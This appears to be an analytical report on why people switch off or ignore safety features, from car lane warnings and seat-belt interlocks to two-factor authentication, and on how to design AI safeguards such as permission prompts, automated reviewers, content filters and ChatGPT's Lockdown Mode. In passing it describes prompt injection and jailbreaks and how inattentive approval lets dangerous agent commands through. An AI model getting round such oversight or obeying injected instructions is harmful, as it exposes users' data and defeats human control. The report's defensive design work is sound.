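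Most of that reduction came from the sandbox, which needs neither a person's attention nor a model's judgement. But the sandbox doesn't protect the project files inside it, and the reviewer doesn't check what happens there. Trębacz and colleagues also warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee of security. Cursor, another maker of coding tools, has introduced a similar reviewer. In *Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak give the same reason for it as Anthropic does, that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts.

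In May 2026, OpenAI still made the user the default reviewer in Codex and left the automated reviewer opt-in. But the configuration it uses for its own staff, described in *Running Codex safely*, turns the automated reviewer on, requires a sandbox and limits network access.

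## Which explanation fits which case

Most people keep the default setting of a safety feature that rarely interrupts them, out of inertia. If a feature interrupts them often, many turn it off or start ignoring it, even if it was on by default, mostly because of friction and false alarms. A preference for control explains fewer cases than people's complaints suggest.

| Case | Starting state | Effort to turn it off | How often it interrupts | How often it is wrong | Who pays and who benefits | Measured use |
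|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane departure systems | Usually on | One button, or a menu | 37 alerts per 100 miles in one large study | Unknown, but any unsignalled lane change sets it off | Driver pays; driver and other road users benefit | On in a third of cars in 2015, 87% in 2023 |
| Speed warnings | On at every start in Europe; off in some American cars | A few seconds, on every trip in Europe | When the car exceeds the limit it has detected | At 10–26% of limit changes in British tests | Driver pays; driver and other road users benefit | Sound on in 14% of American cars; no European figures |
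| 1974 seat-belt interlock | Mandatory | Unplugging a sensor | At every start | Malfunctions affected 19% of drivers | People in the front seats pay and benefit | Disabled in a third of cars |
| Two-factor authentication | Opt-in, later default-on at Google | A change in the account settings | At some or all logins | Nearly every request goes to the rightful owner | User pays; user and people whose data the account holds benefit | About 6% of Google accounts when opt-in |
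| Parental controls | Opt-in supervision; default-on teen settings | Under-16s on Instagram need a parent's permission | Rarely for parents, often for teens | Little data | Parent sets them up; teen lives with the limits and is meant to benefit | 0.7% for Snapchat supervision, 97% for Instagram's teen settings |
| Permission prompts | Default-on until August 2026 | One setting, or a broad allow-rule | Before most commands | Users approved 97% | Programmer pays; programmer and anyone whose data the agent can reach benefit | On in 75% of sessions, but testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands |

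The cases differ in several ways at once, so we can't tell from the table alone which difference matters. Controlled experiments can isolate some of the causes, but most of these experiments studied choices that didn't involve safety features.

### How strongly defaults affect choices

Inertia has the most experimental support of the six explanations. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, that compared opt-out and opt-in versions of a choice. Making an option the default raised its uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). For yes-or-no choices, this came to about 27 percentage points. But the effect varied widely, and was positive and significant in 46 datasets, not significant in ten, and negative in two.

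For a yes-or-no choice, researchers can calculate *d* from the shares of people who say yes under the two conditions, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

*d* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂

By this formula, an effect of 0.68 would raise the use of a feature from 6% to about 31%. The contrasts in the six cases are much larger. On Instagram, 1.8% of teens turned on an opt-in break reminder, while 97% of those aged 13 to 15 kept the default-on settings, which gives a *d* of about 2.5. Defaults alone sometimes have effects this large. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite organ donation, where the share of registered donors is in the high nineties in opt-out countries and in the tens in opt-in ones. But the Instagram comparison involves different features, and younger teens need permission to change the settings. Google's automatic enrolment also did the set-up for users. An apparent default effect is often the combined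 effect of the default, less work for the user and sometimes a restriction on changing the setting.

Jachimowicz and colleagues also looked at why defaults work. Two trained coders rated how much each study's default looked like a recommendation, felt like something people already had, or saved them effort. Defaults had larger effects in studies that scored higher on the first two, but saving effort made no detectable difference. We can infer little about safety features from this last result, because few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out, as real designs do. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box and later required a notarised statement. Carmakers made a smaller change of the same kind when they moved the off switch for lane systems from a button to a menu.

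### The dispute over nudges

A default is one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves all the options open. Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined 447 effects of nudges from 212 publications and found an average effect size of 0.43. Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, which inflates such averages. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, re-analysed the data with a method that estimates and corrects for this bias. The average fell to 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.14. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also found an average close to zero.

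The result weakens the case for defaults less than the case for other nudges. Maier and colleagues found strong evidence that nudges that only provide information have no effect on average. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, including defaults, the corrected estimate was 0.12, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.43, and the evidence was almost evenly balanced between some effect and none. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate was 0.23, and the evidence for an effect was about three times as strong as the evidence for none.

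Critics replied that an average over such different interventions means little. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of observed effects were positive. The corrections assume that the true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If that curve is centred near zero, almost half of all nudges must backfire, and most of those results must have gone unpublished. The same data could arise if most nudges did very little and a few did a lot. Replication Index estimates that the positive effects average 0.37, but this can't show that nudges work on average, because an average of positive effects is always positive. Both sides accept that effects vary widely and that some nudges may work well.

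*A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) also reports a small average effect, 0.173 before correction for publication bias and 0.063 after. It covers 269 meta-analyses of interventions in health, finance and sustainability, including incentives as well as nudges.

For safety features, the dispute casts more doubt on messages than on defaults. The best headline in Facebook's two-factor experiments raised clicks by a third, but from a base of about 1%. By the formula above, that is a *d* of about 0.03, close to the corrected average for all nudges. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked their studies of defaults for publication bias and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects seemed to be missing, although they urged caution because the results varied so much. The true average for defaults may well be below 0.68, but it is unlikely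 to be zero.

Defaults seem to matter most when people decide quickly. Four experiments and a pooled analysis in *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) found that a default's advantage was larger when people had little time to decide, and trivial or absent when they had longer. This may help explain why inertia weakens when a feature keeps interrupting. A driver who hears a lane alert every few miles has many chances to reconsider the setting, while someone whose account Google has enrolled may hardly think about it. But the experiments tested time to decide, not repeated interruptions, so the link is only a plausible guess.

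The cases don't fully show whether people leave a feature untouched out of inertia or ignorance. But ignorance can't explain why drivers turned off a beep they heard every day or why programmers approved prompts without reading them.

### Two kinds of friction

Friction can either protect a setting or undermine it. The effort of finding an off switch keeps a feature on, while the effort of living with the feature gives people a reason to look for the switch. Someone who thinks only about effort will turn a feature off when

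number of interruptions × cost of each interruption > effort of turning it off

Suppose that finding the setting takes 30 seconds and that a driver dislikes each alert as much as losing one second. At the median rates in the General Motors study, turning off the lane warning would make up for the 30 seconds within three 30-mile commutes, while turning off the collision alert would take about 100 commutes. A programmer who spends five seconds on each permission prompt would make up for the 30 seconds after six prompts, which can appear within minutes. Turning off a feature that never interrupts saves no time, so its default can stay in place for years.

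European rules on speed assistance make drivers turn the system off again on every trip, so doing this is worth the effort only if that trip's warnings would bother the driver more than turning it off.

Research on other behaviour also suggests that effort matters. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) compared 144 effects of interventions that reduced friction with 40 effects of interventions that added it (sludge). Interventions that changed how much effort a choice required had the largest average effect of the six types studied, 0.52, compared with about 0.20 for those aimed at attention or memory. Publication bias may have inflated all these figures, but it would explain the ranking only if it was stronger in studies of effort.

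Passkeys cut the average login from 31.2 seconds to 8.5 and spread quickly, even where users had to set them up themselves. So an opt-in security feature can avoid the usual low uptake if it makes life easier for users.

Time is a poor measure of some interruptions, though. A lane departure beep takes no time, but drivers still found it annoying. They turned off vibrating warnings less often, which suggests that an alert's unpleasantness matters as well as its frequency. The friction explanation can become circular, because if friction includes everything people dislike about a feature, it can explain any refusal after the fact. The explanation is useful only where researchers can measure the burden separately from the decision to turn the feature off, as they can with alerts per mile or seconds per login.

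### What false alarms add

The effect of false alarms is harder to isolate because none of the six cases includes an experiment that changed how often a warning was false and left everything else the same. Ordinary usage data are a poor substitute because almost every alarm is false when a danger is rare. A system that sounds more often therefore also gives more false alarms, and either the total number of alarms or the number of false ones could be the reason people turn it off.

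People don't seem to reject a feature just because most of its interruptions are needless. Most General Motors drivers kept collision alerts on even though few of the alerts were useful. Most people who accepted Facebook's prompt to turn on two-factor authentication kept it, even though nearly all requests for a code are unnecessary. People apparently tolerate needless interruptions if they don't get many of them.

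False alarms may have more effect on whether people respond to a warning than on whether they leave it on. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) describes an extreme case. Browsers warn users when a website's security certificate is invalid, which could mean that an attacker is impersonating the site. But fake login pages at the time almost never used certificates, and the few that did used valid ones, so almost all the warnings came from legitimate sites with expired or badly configured certificates. Herley found no evidence that a certificate warning had ever saved anyone from harm. Users who learned to click past the warnings had drawn the right conclusion from experience, even though that habit would be dangerous in a real attack.

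Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant comes closest to directly testing whether people respond more to reliable warnings. Filtering out harmless actions raised the share of prompts that concerned a real problem from 39% (7 of 18) to 70% (7 of 10), but people who saw only the filtered prompts did not block more of the seven problem actions.

This is weak evidence against the importance of reliability. The groups were small, and people may not notice how reliable prompts are after seeing only ten. Both percentages are also far higher than programmers are likely to see in practice, where nearly all prompts concern harmless commands. An improvement from one real danger in 1,000 prompts to one in ten might have a much larger effect.

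Mistakes may also damage trust in a machine more than trust in a person. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people lost confidence in a statistical forecast more quickly than in a human one after seeing both make the same mistake. They often avoided the algorithm even when they had seen it do better than the person. If drivers react to cars the same way, one sudden stop for no reason could outweigh months of correct braking. That would fit the British survey in which 34% of drivers turned off emergency braking at least sometimes. But forecasts are very different from alarms, and drivers can't compare their car with a human who makes the same mistakes.

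### A little control is often enough

The best evidence that people value control for its own sake comes from experiments on forecasting. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), 288 people predicted how well real high school students had done on a maths test, with bonuses of up to $5 for accuracy. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by an average of 17.5 percentiles. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. Those who could adjust the forecasts also forecast more accurately and earned more, because more of them relied on the model.

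A second study, with 816 people, varied how much they could adjust the model's forecasts. Among those who could change nothing, 47% chose the model, compared with 71% of those who could change a forecast by 10 or 5 percentiles and 68% of those who could change it by only 2. A change of 2 percentiles can remove at most about a ninth of an average error of 17.5, so participants could not have gained much accuracy from it. They seem to have wanted some say in the result, even a little, unless they overestimated what such small changes could do.

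Later experiments mostly support this finding. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with forecasts of bicycle rentals and registered their plan in advance. Showing some participants how the model worked made no significant difference to the share who chose it (64%, versus 60% of the rest). *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* replicated the effect of letting people change a model's output, but found that letting them influence its design had only a limited effect. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also called *Overcoming algorithm aversion*, only partly confirmed the original result.

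In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 people chose between a model's forecasts and another person's, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. Most chose the model even when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. Letting them adjust the forecasts raised the share choosing the model by only 7 percentage points.

| Experiment | Alternative to the model | Chose a model they could not adjust | Chose a model they could adjust |
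|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, first study | Own forecast | 32% | 73–76% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, second study | Own forecast | 47% | 68–71% |
| Bohlen and colleagues | Own forecast | 51% | 74% |
| Sele and Chugunova | Another person's forecast | 66% | 73% |

The small gain in the last row suggests that control matters more when people would otherwise rely on their own judgement, as drivers and programmers usually would. However, people in that experiment were less likely to correct the forecasts with the largest errors, and their changes made the results less accurate on average.

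In the 2016 inspections, lane departure systems were 35% more likely to be on in cars that could correct their own course than in cars that only warned the driver. If drivers cared most about control, they would have kept the warnings, which leave all the steering to them, and turned off the systems that steer or brake by themselves. Many of the correcting systems may have worked better. But drivers also kept their hands on the wheel, and the forecasting experiments suggest that partial control can be enough. That may also be why a demonstration of the override reassured British buyers of cars with speed assistance.

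This explanation fits permission prompts less well. The prompts gave programmers the final say over nearly every command, yet 62% of users had at some point turned off all checks or clicked "don't ask again", giving up control to save effort. A minority do seem to value being asked, such as the 22.4% of software practitioners in one survey who refused to give blanket permission.

Control appears to matter most in three situations. The first is before people have tried a feature, as with cars that slow themselves down. The second is when there is no approved way to refuse, as with the 1974 interlock, which annoyed some owners enough that they wrote to Congress. The third is when one person sets a restriction and another has to live with it. A teenager who changes a phone's time zone to get around Quiet Hours wants to use ChatGPT when a parent has said no, and isn't reacting to false alarms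 or a slow login.

### When refusal makes sense

Some people leave a safety feature off because it costs them more than it is worth. Herley argued that this is true of most security advice, and that users who ignore it are behaving rationally. By his reasoning, a precaution is worthwhile only if

cost of the precaution < Δ*p* × *H*

where Δ*p* is the reduction in the user's yearly chance of harm and *H* is the size of the harm.

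In one of Herley's examples, an attack hits 1% of users a year and takes each victim 10 hours to clear up. The average user therefore loses 0.01 × 10 hours, or six minutes a year. A precaution that takes more than about one second a day uses more time than the attack does, even if it stops the attack completely. University login records suggest that two-factor authentication takes the average user tens of minutes a year. If it takes 20 minutes a year and an attack takes 10 hours to clear up, it has to lower the yearly risk by more than 20 ÷ 600, or about 3.3 percentage points, to save time. Anyone whose risk is already below 3.3% would spend more time using it than it could save them.

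This calculation leaves out money, lost photographs, worry, and harm to other people, such as those whose data thieves took from Snowflake's business customers. Herley dealt with money separately and found that American banks refunded most of what thieves stole from their customers. His figures are from 2009, and an email account now often gives access to many other accounts, so *H* may be much larger today.

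A precaution can be worthwhile for a few people but not for most. Redmiles and colleagues illustrated this with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. They assumed that a quarter of the workers had a 20% yearly risk of being hacked and the rest had a 1% risk. If everyone had to use two-factor authentication, every 1,000 workers would lose a total of $126 a week. If only those who stood to gain used it, they would gain $96. Redmiles and colleagues called these values fairly arbitrary, so the dollar amounts matter less than the change from a loss to a gain.

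People may not always reason this way. In the mock-bank experiment by Redmiles and colleagues, participants responded to the stated risk, but only about half made the choice that paid best. Their decisions also depended on how they got the money. The odds of turning on the second factor were 2.3 times as high for those who began with the full $5 as for those who earned it a dollar at a time. This difference may be partly sensible, because the second group had less to lose in the first few days. It also fits the common finding that people work harder to protect what they have than to gain the same amount.

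The driving data are consistent with both friction and reasoned refusal. High-mileage drivers face more danger, yet they were more likely to turn off lane warnings in the General Motors study and to disable the interlock in 1974. But they also get more alerts. If the benefit and the annoyance both grow in proportion to mileage, driving more doesn't change which is larger. It only gives drivers who already dislike the warning more reason to spend 30 seconds turning it off.

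### Cases that test the pattern

Many users found ways around permission prompts that were on from the start, but the default still had an effect, since checks were on at the start of 75% of sessions. A default mainly influences the activation rate, while frequent interruptions can lower both that rate and the share of alerts that people act on. A company that measures only how many users have a feature on could therefore mistake a feature that everyone ignores for a success.

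Blind-spot monitors also signal often, but a small light barely interrupts the driver, which may be why almost all drivers kept them on. Similarly, American drivers had visual speed warnings on far more often than audible ones. In a car with both, the two warnings use the same reading of the speed limit and make the same mistakes, so accuracy can't explain the gap. The sound is more intrusive and was also off by default in some cars, and both probably contributed.

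The interlock interrupted drivers at every start, and a third of them had it disabled, which fits the pattern. It also roughly doubled belt use in new cars, so a feature can irritate most of its users and still protect many of them. Inertia helped, because many drivers who wanted to disable the interlock never got round to it. Resentment at being forced is a better explanation than interruption or inertia for why Congress ended the requirement.

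Supervision tools for parents support the first half of the pattern. They hardly interrupt parents, so annoyance can't explain why so few families used them. The likely causes are inertia, friction and ignorance. Setting up the tools takes effort, and on Snapchat it also requires the teen's agreement. The 97% who kept Instagram's teen settings are weaker evidence, because those settings do interrupt teens and some teens could not change them.

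The biggest confound is that companies choose the defaults. They are more likely to turn a feature on for everyone if they expect people to accept it, and to leave it off if they expect complaints or lost revenue. Meta declined to turn its break reminder on by default for younger teens because of the effect on its core metrics. Some default-on features may therefore be widely used partly because they bother people little, and some opt-in features would be unpopular even if they were on by default.

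The effect of interruptions is also hard to isolate, because the features that interrupt most tend to be wrong most often, and many were easy to turn off. The cases span five decades and very different users, from car renters in 1972 to professional software testers in 2026. Only the General Motors study measured both how often alerts came and how long drivers kept them on. The pattern comes from the same six cases it is meant to explain, so their agreement with it is weaker evidence than a correct prediction about a seventh case would be.

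An experiment could test whether frequent interruptions weaken defaults by giving people the same feature in four versions: on or off at the start, with frequent or rare interruptions. If they do, the starting setting should make a large difference to whether people use the feature after a year when interruptions are rare, and a much smaller one when they are frequent. If the difference is the same either way, interruptions do not weaken defaults, and something else about these six cases must explain the contrast.

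## Designing AI safeguards that depend on users

Many AI safeguards do nothing until someone acts, such as a user approving a command, a parent linking an account, or a developer switching on a filter. The six cases suggest that safeguards should require action as rarely as possible, because many people turn off a safeguard that keeps interrupting them or stop reading its messages. In an invented example of an assistant that shops for its users, asking them to confirm every purchase leaves them worse off than having no safeguard.

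### Safeguards that wait for someone to act

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used AI agents from public sources. Consumer products usually had some protection built in, while platforms on which businesses build their own agents mostly left customers to choose whether to add safety modules. The researchers found no documented guardrails (limits on what an agent may do or produce) for nine of the 30 agents. They did not test the agents, so some of the nine may have undocumented guardrails.

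| Safeguard | Who has to act | If nobody acts | What is known about use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving an agent's actions | The user, at every prompt | The agent waits | Claude Code users approved 97% of prompts |
| Watching an agent and stopping it | The user | The agent carries on | 20 of 30 agents document a way to stop them; no figures on use |
| Linking a teen's ChatGPT account | A parent and the teen | No alert reaches the parent | Apparently unpublished |
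| Turning on a restricted mode | The user or a workplace administrator | The assistant keeps its full access to the web | Apparently unpublished |
| Reporting bad behaviour | Whoever notices it | The company may never hear of it | Apparently unpublished |
| Setting content filters on a model interface | The developer | The provider's default applies | Apparently unpublished |

Of the safeguards that depend on users, reporting tools are the ones people have the least reason to use, because the benefit goes mostly to others. Someone who has just undone an agent's mistake has already solved their own problem. A company can make reporting easier by putting the report button next to the undo control. Reports also miss any harm that users don't notice, so a company that receives few reports can't conclude that little is going wrong.

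### Content filters that developers set

A company that builds a product on someone else's model usually accesses it through a programming interface. The provider may offer filters with the interface, which are separate models that check the main model's inputs and outputs. Providers differ in whether these filters run by default.

Google's *Safety settings* lists adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content, dangerous content and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules). All are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. In July 2024, Google blocked anything with a medium or high probability of harm by default, but by November 2025 it had stopped blocking by default on its newer stable models. Google always blocks some content, such as material that endangers children, and developers can't change that.

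Google's reason is that the models are now safe enough for most uses. If so, the safeguard has moved from the developer's settings into the model's training, where nobody has to switch it on. But the default makes Google's claim harder for developers to check. According to *Safety and content filters*, Google's guide for cloud customers, the "off" setting returns no harm scores, so a developer who keeps it can't see what a filter would have caught. Another setting blocks nothing and still returns the scores, but Google restricts who may use it.

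Microsoft's content filters are on by default. *Configure content filters* explains that they block violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm of medium or high severity. Any customer may make them stricter or looser, but only approved customers may turn them off. At the end of 2025, only "managed customers" could apply for approval, and Microsoft was not accepting new managed customers.

| Provider | Default | What the developer can change |
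|---|---|---|
| Google, for Gemini 2.5 and later | Adjustable filters off | Turn each one on at any of three levels |
| Microsoft | Filters on for medium and high severity | Adjust the level; turning them off needs approval |
| Amazon Bedrock | The customer configures the filters | Which filters run and how strict they are |
| OpenAI's moderation check | Runs only when the developer's software calls it | Whether to call it and what to do with the result |

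The last row comes from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), which compares what four providers offer. Developers might leave out OpenAI's check because they forget it or want to avoid the extra work, but not because of price, since it is free. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the Amazon filters.

Microsoft's defaults have gaps too. Microsoft turns on the shield against jailbreak attempts by users but not the one against malicious instructions hidden in documents, perhaps because the latter works only if the developer formats the documents in a particular way. Microsoft's *Guardrails overview* also says that when a developer gives an agent its own guardrail, it completely replaces the one on the underlying model. A company that sets strict filters on its models can therefore lose them without noticing if one team gives an agent looser ones.

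False alarms give developers a reason to loosen the filters. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a developer reports that Microsoft's filter blocked a harmless French instruction to ask users whether they prefer the formal or the informal "you". The filter had labelled it sexual content of medium severity, the lowest level it blocks by default. One complaint doesn't show how common such errors are.

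None of these providers appears to have published data on how developers set the filters. Such data would be a good test of inertia, because Google and Microsoft offer similar filters with opposite defaults. If most developers keep the defaults, two similar apps can give their users very different protection just because they run on different clouds.

### A restricted mode for the few who need it

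ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is an opt-in feature that protects against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to make the assistant misbehave. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), organisations could use it from February 2026 and personal account holders from June.

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* explains that the setting limits ChatGPT to browsing stored copies of web pages, stops it from downloading files, and turns off its agent and deep research features. A hidden instruction may still mislead the assistant, but the assistant has fewer ways to send the user's data to an attacker.

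OpenAI calls the mode "not necessary for most users", and making it opt-in seems right because it removes so much functionality. It should therefore be judged by how many people at high risk, such as executives and security staff, have it on, even if few users overall do. OpenAI lets workplace administrators assign the mode to them, so protection doesn't depend on each person finding the setting. Facebook went further by requiring two-factor authentication for journalists and officials.

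A personal user can also turn Lockdown Mode off for one chat, so someone who needs a single live web search doesn't have to give up protection in other chats. However, the mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so people who turn it on and then use Codex may wrongly believe they are protected there.

OpenAI also puts an "Elevated Risk" label on certain features, such as internet access for Codex. The label may help somewhat because users see it while deciding whether to turn the feature on, though the research on nudges gives little reason to expect much from a label alone. OpenAI plans to remove the label once a feature's safeguards are good enough, which should keep the labels rare enough for people to notice.

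### Who should carry the safeguard

Designing a safeguard starts with deciding who should be responsible for it. Users know what they want, so they should set a budget or say which files an agent may touch. A company that deploys an AI product knows its customers, so it should decide what content to allow. A game studio may need violent dialogue that a homework app ought to block. The model maker sees attacks on many products and can train a model or an automated reviewer against them, which no single user could do.

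The job of setting up a safeguard should generally go to whoever has the necessary knowledge and can act with the least effort. But if that person has little reason to act, like the employees of Snowflake's customers who went without two-factor authentication, someone with more at stake should make the decision. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) describes one way to do this in a large company. A central security team can now impose a set of filters on every account instead of relying on each developer to set them up.

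Some companies will not want a safeguard to work. Ansari examined 20 ways of controlling a model while people are using it, and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. But that assumes the company deploying the model cooperates. Further training can remove controls inside a model, while controls on the platform that runs it can survive. A safeguard meant to restrain the deploying company therefore has to be run by the platform or the model maker.

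### How the safeguard should start

Whether a safeguard should be on by default depends on who is harmed if it is off, whether anyone can undo the harm, and how often the safeguard is wrong.

| Starting state | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | Few people need it, it removes useful functions, and the user bears most of the risk | Lockdown Mode |
| Default-on | Most people benefit, and they can easily correct its mistakes | An automated reviewer for a coding agent |
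| On again each session | Other people share the risk, but users sometimes have good reason to turn it off | Speed assistance in European cars |
| Mandatory | The harm falls on people who had no say or is permanent, and the safeguard is rarely wrong | Google's blocks on content that endangers children |

A mandatory safeguard that is often wrong is likely to provoke the kind of backlash that ended the seat-belt interlock. If the harm is serious but the safeguard makes many mistakes, the company should reduce the mistakes or give people a quick way to appeal before making the safeguard mandatory.

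The arithmetic of false alarms shows how good a safeguard has to be. As before, *p* is the share of actions that are dangerous, *h* the share of those that the safeguard stops, and *f* the share of harmless actions that it interrupts. Let *H* be the cost of a dangerous action and *C* the cost of a needless interruption. The safeguard pays for itself when

*p* × *h* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *C*

Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. A prompt before every action has an *f* of 100%, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. At those rates, prompts are worthwhile only if the harm from a dangerous action is more than about 7,300 times the burden of answering a prompt. If each answer takes five seconds, a dangerous action would have to take more than ten hours to put right.

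An automated reviewer that stops 89% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones is worth using if a dangerous action does at least about 4.5 times as much harm as a needless block. The margin is wide enough that this holds even though the two rates come from different tests of different versions of Anthropic's reviewer, and a block takes longer to deal with than a prompt.

### When to ask, and what to offer besides "off"

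A few decisions are still worth asking users about. Claude Code users rejected plans far more often than single actions, so they evidently read the plans. Staufer and colleagues found that four of the 30 agents, all of them browser agents, asked for approval only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. People can judge a payment without technical knowledge, and such requests are infrequent.

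A company can test whether a prompt protects anyone by occasionally planting a request that looks dangerous but can't do any damage, as Anthropic did. If people approve most of these requests, the prompt gives little protection and the company should replace it. The company can also ask users for information earlier. In a test by Yang and colleagues, one sentence about which files were off limits made both agents and reviewers far more reliable.

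Users also need a way to reduce a safeguard's interruptions without turning it off. If turning it off is the only alternative, an annoyed user will do that, even if slightly fewer interruptions would have been enough. Anthropic has added an option to Claude Code's prompts that approves the current command and sends later ones to the automated reviewer. The option appears when the user is most tempted to stop the prompts altogether. When the agent in auto mode first tries to read a file outside the project, the user can allow or refuse, and can make either choice permanent or be asked again next time.

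### What to measure and publish

Besides the activation rate, a company should publish how often people or the reviewer stop a danger planted as a test, and how often they stop something harmless. It should also report how many users turn the safeguard off and how soon, because a feature that people abandon after a month has a different problem from one they never try.

Counts of blocked actions are easier to collect but hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a payroll company, the reviewer blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions, and calls this evidence that the reviewer is "doing real work". A reviewer that often wrongly blocks actions could produce the same figure. Published rates would also let rating organisations reward acceptance directly, which the car-safety protocols don't yet do.

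### A worked example: an assistant that spends money

In an example with invented figures, an AI assistant makes 10,000 purchases for its users. Some are wrong because the assistant misunderstood the request or bought from a fake shop.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Small purchases | 9,500, with an average loss of $15 if wrong |
| Large or irreversible purchases | 500, with an average loss of $400 if wrong |
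| Share of purchases that are wrong | 1% |
| Cost of each interruption | 10 cents |
| Opt-in confirmation | Covers 5% of purchases; these users catch half of the wrong ones |
| Confirmation of every purchase | Users catch 15% of the wrong ones |
| Automated reviewer | Stops 80% of wrong purchases and 0.5% of correct ones |
| Confirmation of large purchases only | Users catch half of the wrong ones that the reviewer misses |

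With no safeguard, 95 small purchases and five large ones go wrong, at a cost of 95 × $15 + 5 × $400 = $3,425. With the reviewer, 19 wrong small purchases and one wrong large purchase get through. Users catch the large one half the time, so the expected loss is 19 × $15 + 0.5 × $400 = $485. The reviewer also stops 76 wrong small purchases and 47 correct ones. Adding the 500 questions about large purchases gives 623 interruptions.

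| Design | Expected losses | Interruptions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | $3,425 | 0 | $3,425 |
| Opt-in confirmation | $3,339 | 500 | $3,389 |
| Confirmation of every purchase | $2,911 | 10,000 | $3,911 |
| Automated review, with confirmation of large purchases | $485 | 623 | $547 |

Opt-in confirmation hardly changes anything, because so few people use it. Confirming every purchase prevents $514 in losses but costs $1,000 in interruptions.

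Confirming everything would cost less than opt-in if users were attentive enough to catch more than about 30% of wrong purchases. That is a realistic possibility, since participants in Yan's experiment caught 60% of the actions that overstepped. At 60%, confirming everything would cost $2,370. Automated review would still cost less, because even perfectly attentive users would spend $1,000 worth of time confirming everything.

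The last design would still come first even if the reviewer caught nothing. It would cost about $2,480, because users would catch half of the wrong large purchases. Confirming everything would cost less only if the reviewer was poor and people were attentive. People would have to catch at least 57% of the wrong purchases if the reviewer caught nothing, and about 64% if it caught 10%.

Which design is better can also depend on how much a needless block costs the user. If the reviewer stops 5% of correct small purchases and the user can't overrule it, about 470 purchases fail. Automated review then becomes worse than opt-in confirmation if each failure costs the user more than about $6, perhaps because a ticket sells out. If users can overrule a block with one tap, a mistaken block costs only 10 cents again.

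But making blocks easy to overrule also weakens the correct ones. The example assumes that users overrule only the reviewer's mistakes. If they instead gave its blocks as little attention as they give ordinary questions, they would let through most of the wrong small purchases and half of the wrong large ones, and the total would rise to about $2,300. Claude Code deals with this by requiring a user who wants to clear a block in conversation to name the action and what makes it dangerous. A shopping assistant could similarly ask the user to confirm the seller and the price.

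The calculation leaves out harm to anyone but the user. It also treats all users alike, although someone who can't afford to lose $400 may reasonably want to confirm more.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

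These duties don't apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* describes the amending law that delayed them, which came into force on 27 July 2026. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates for the high-risk rules as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The delay for stand-alone systems is 16 months. Companies must already support their staff's understanding of AI.

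Awareness of automation bias is unlikely to be enough. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated and still approved most of the dangerous commands. A provider that wanted to know whether people were overseeing its system "effectively" would plant errors and measure how many they catch. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, the Act generally requires two people to verify each match separately. Two inattentive people could still miss most errors. If each catches 13.6%, together they would catch about 25%, or fewer if they tend to miss the same ones.

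Most shopping assistants and coding agents would not count as high-risk under the Act. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may cover some of them, because it applies to software and connected devices sold in the EU. Makers must supply these products with secure default settings and let users restore those settings, though a maker and a business customer may agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. Where automatic security updates are suitable, they must be on by default, and users must be able to postpone them or easily opt out. As adopted in 2024, the law applies these duties from 11 December 2027. Makers have had to report severe incidents and actively exploited weaknesses since 11 September 2026.

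An agent that people install on their computers probably falls under this law, while a chatbot that runs only as a website mostly doesn't. The law concerns security rather than harmful content, so it would not determine whether Google's filters should be on. Neither act requires companies to publish activation rates, whereas the rules on speed assistance require carmakers to report activation rates to the Commission.

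### Objections to switching safeguards on for people

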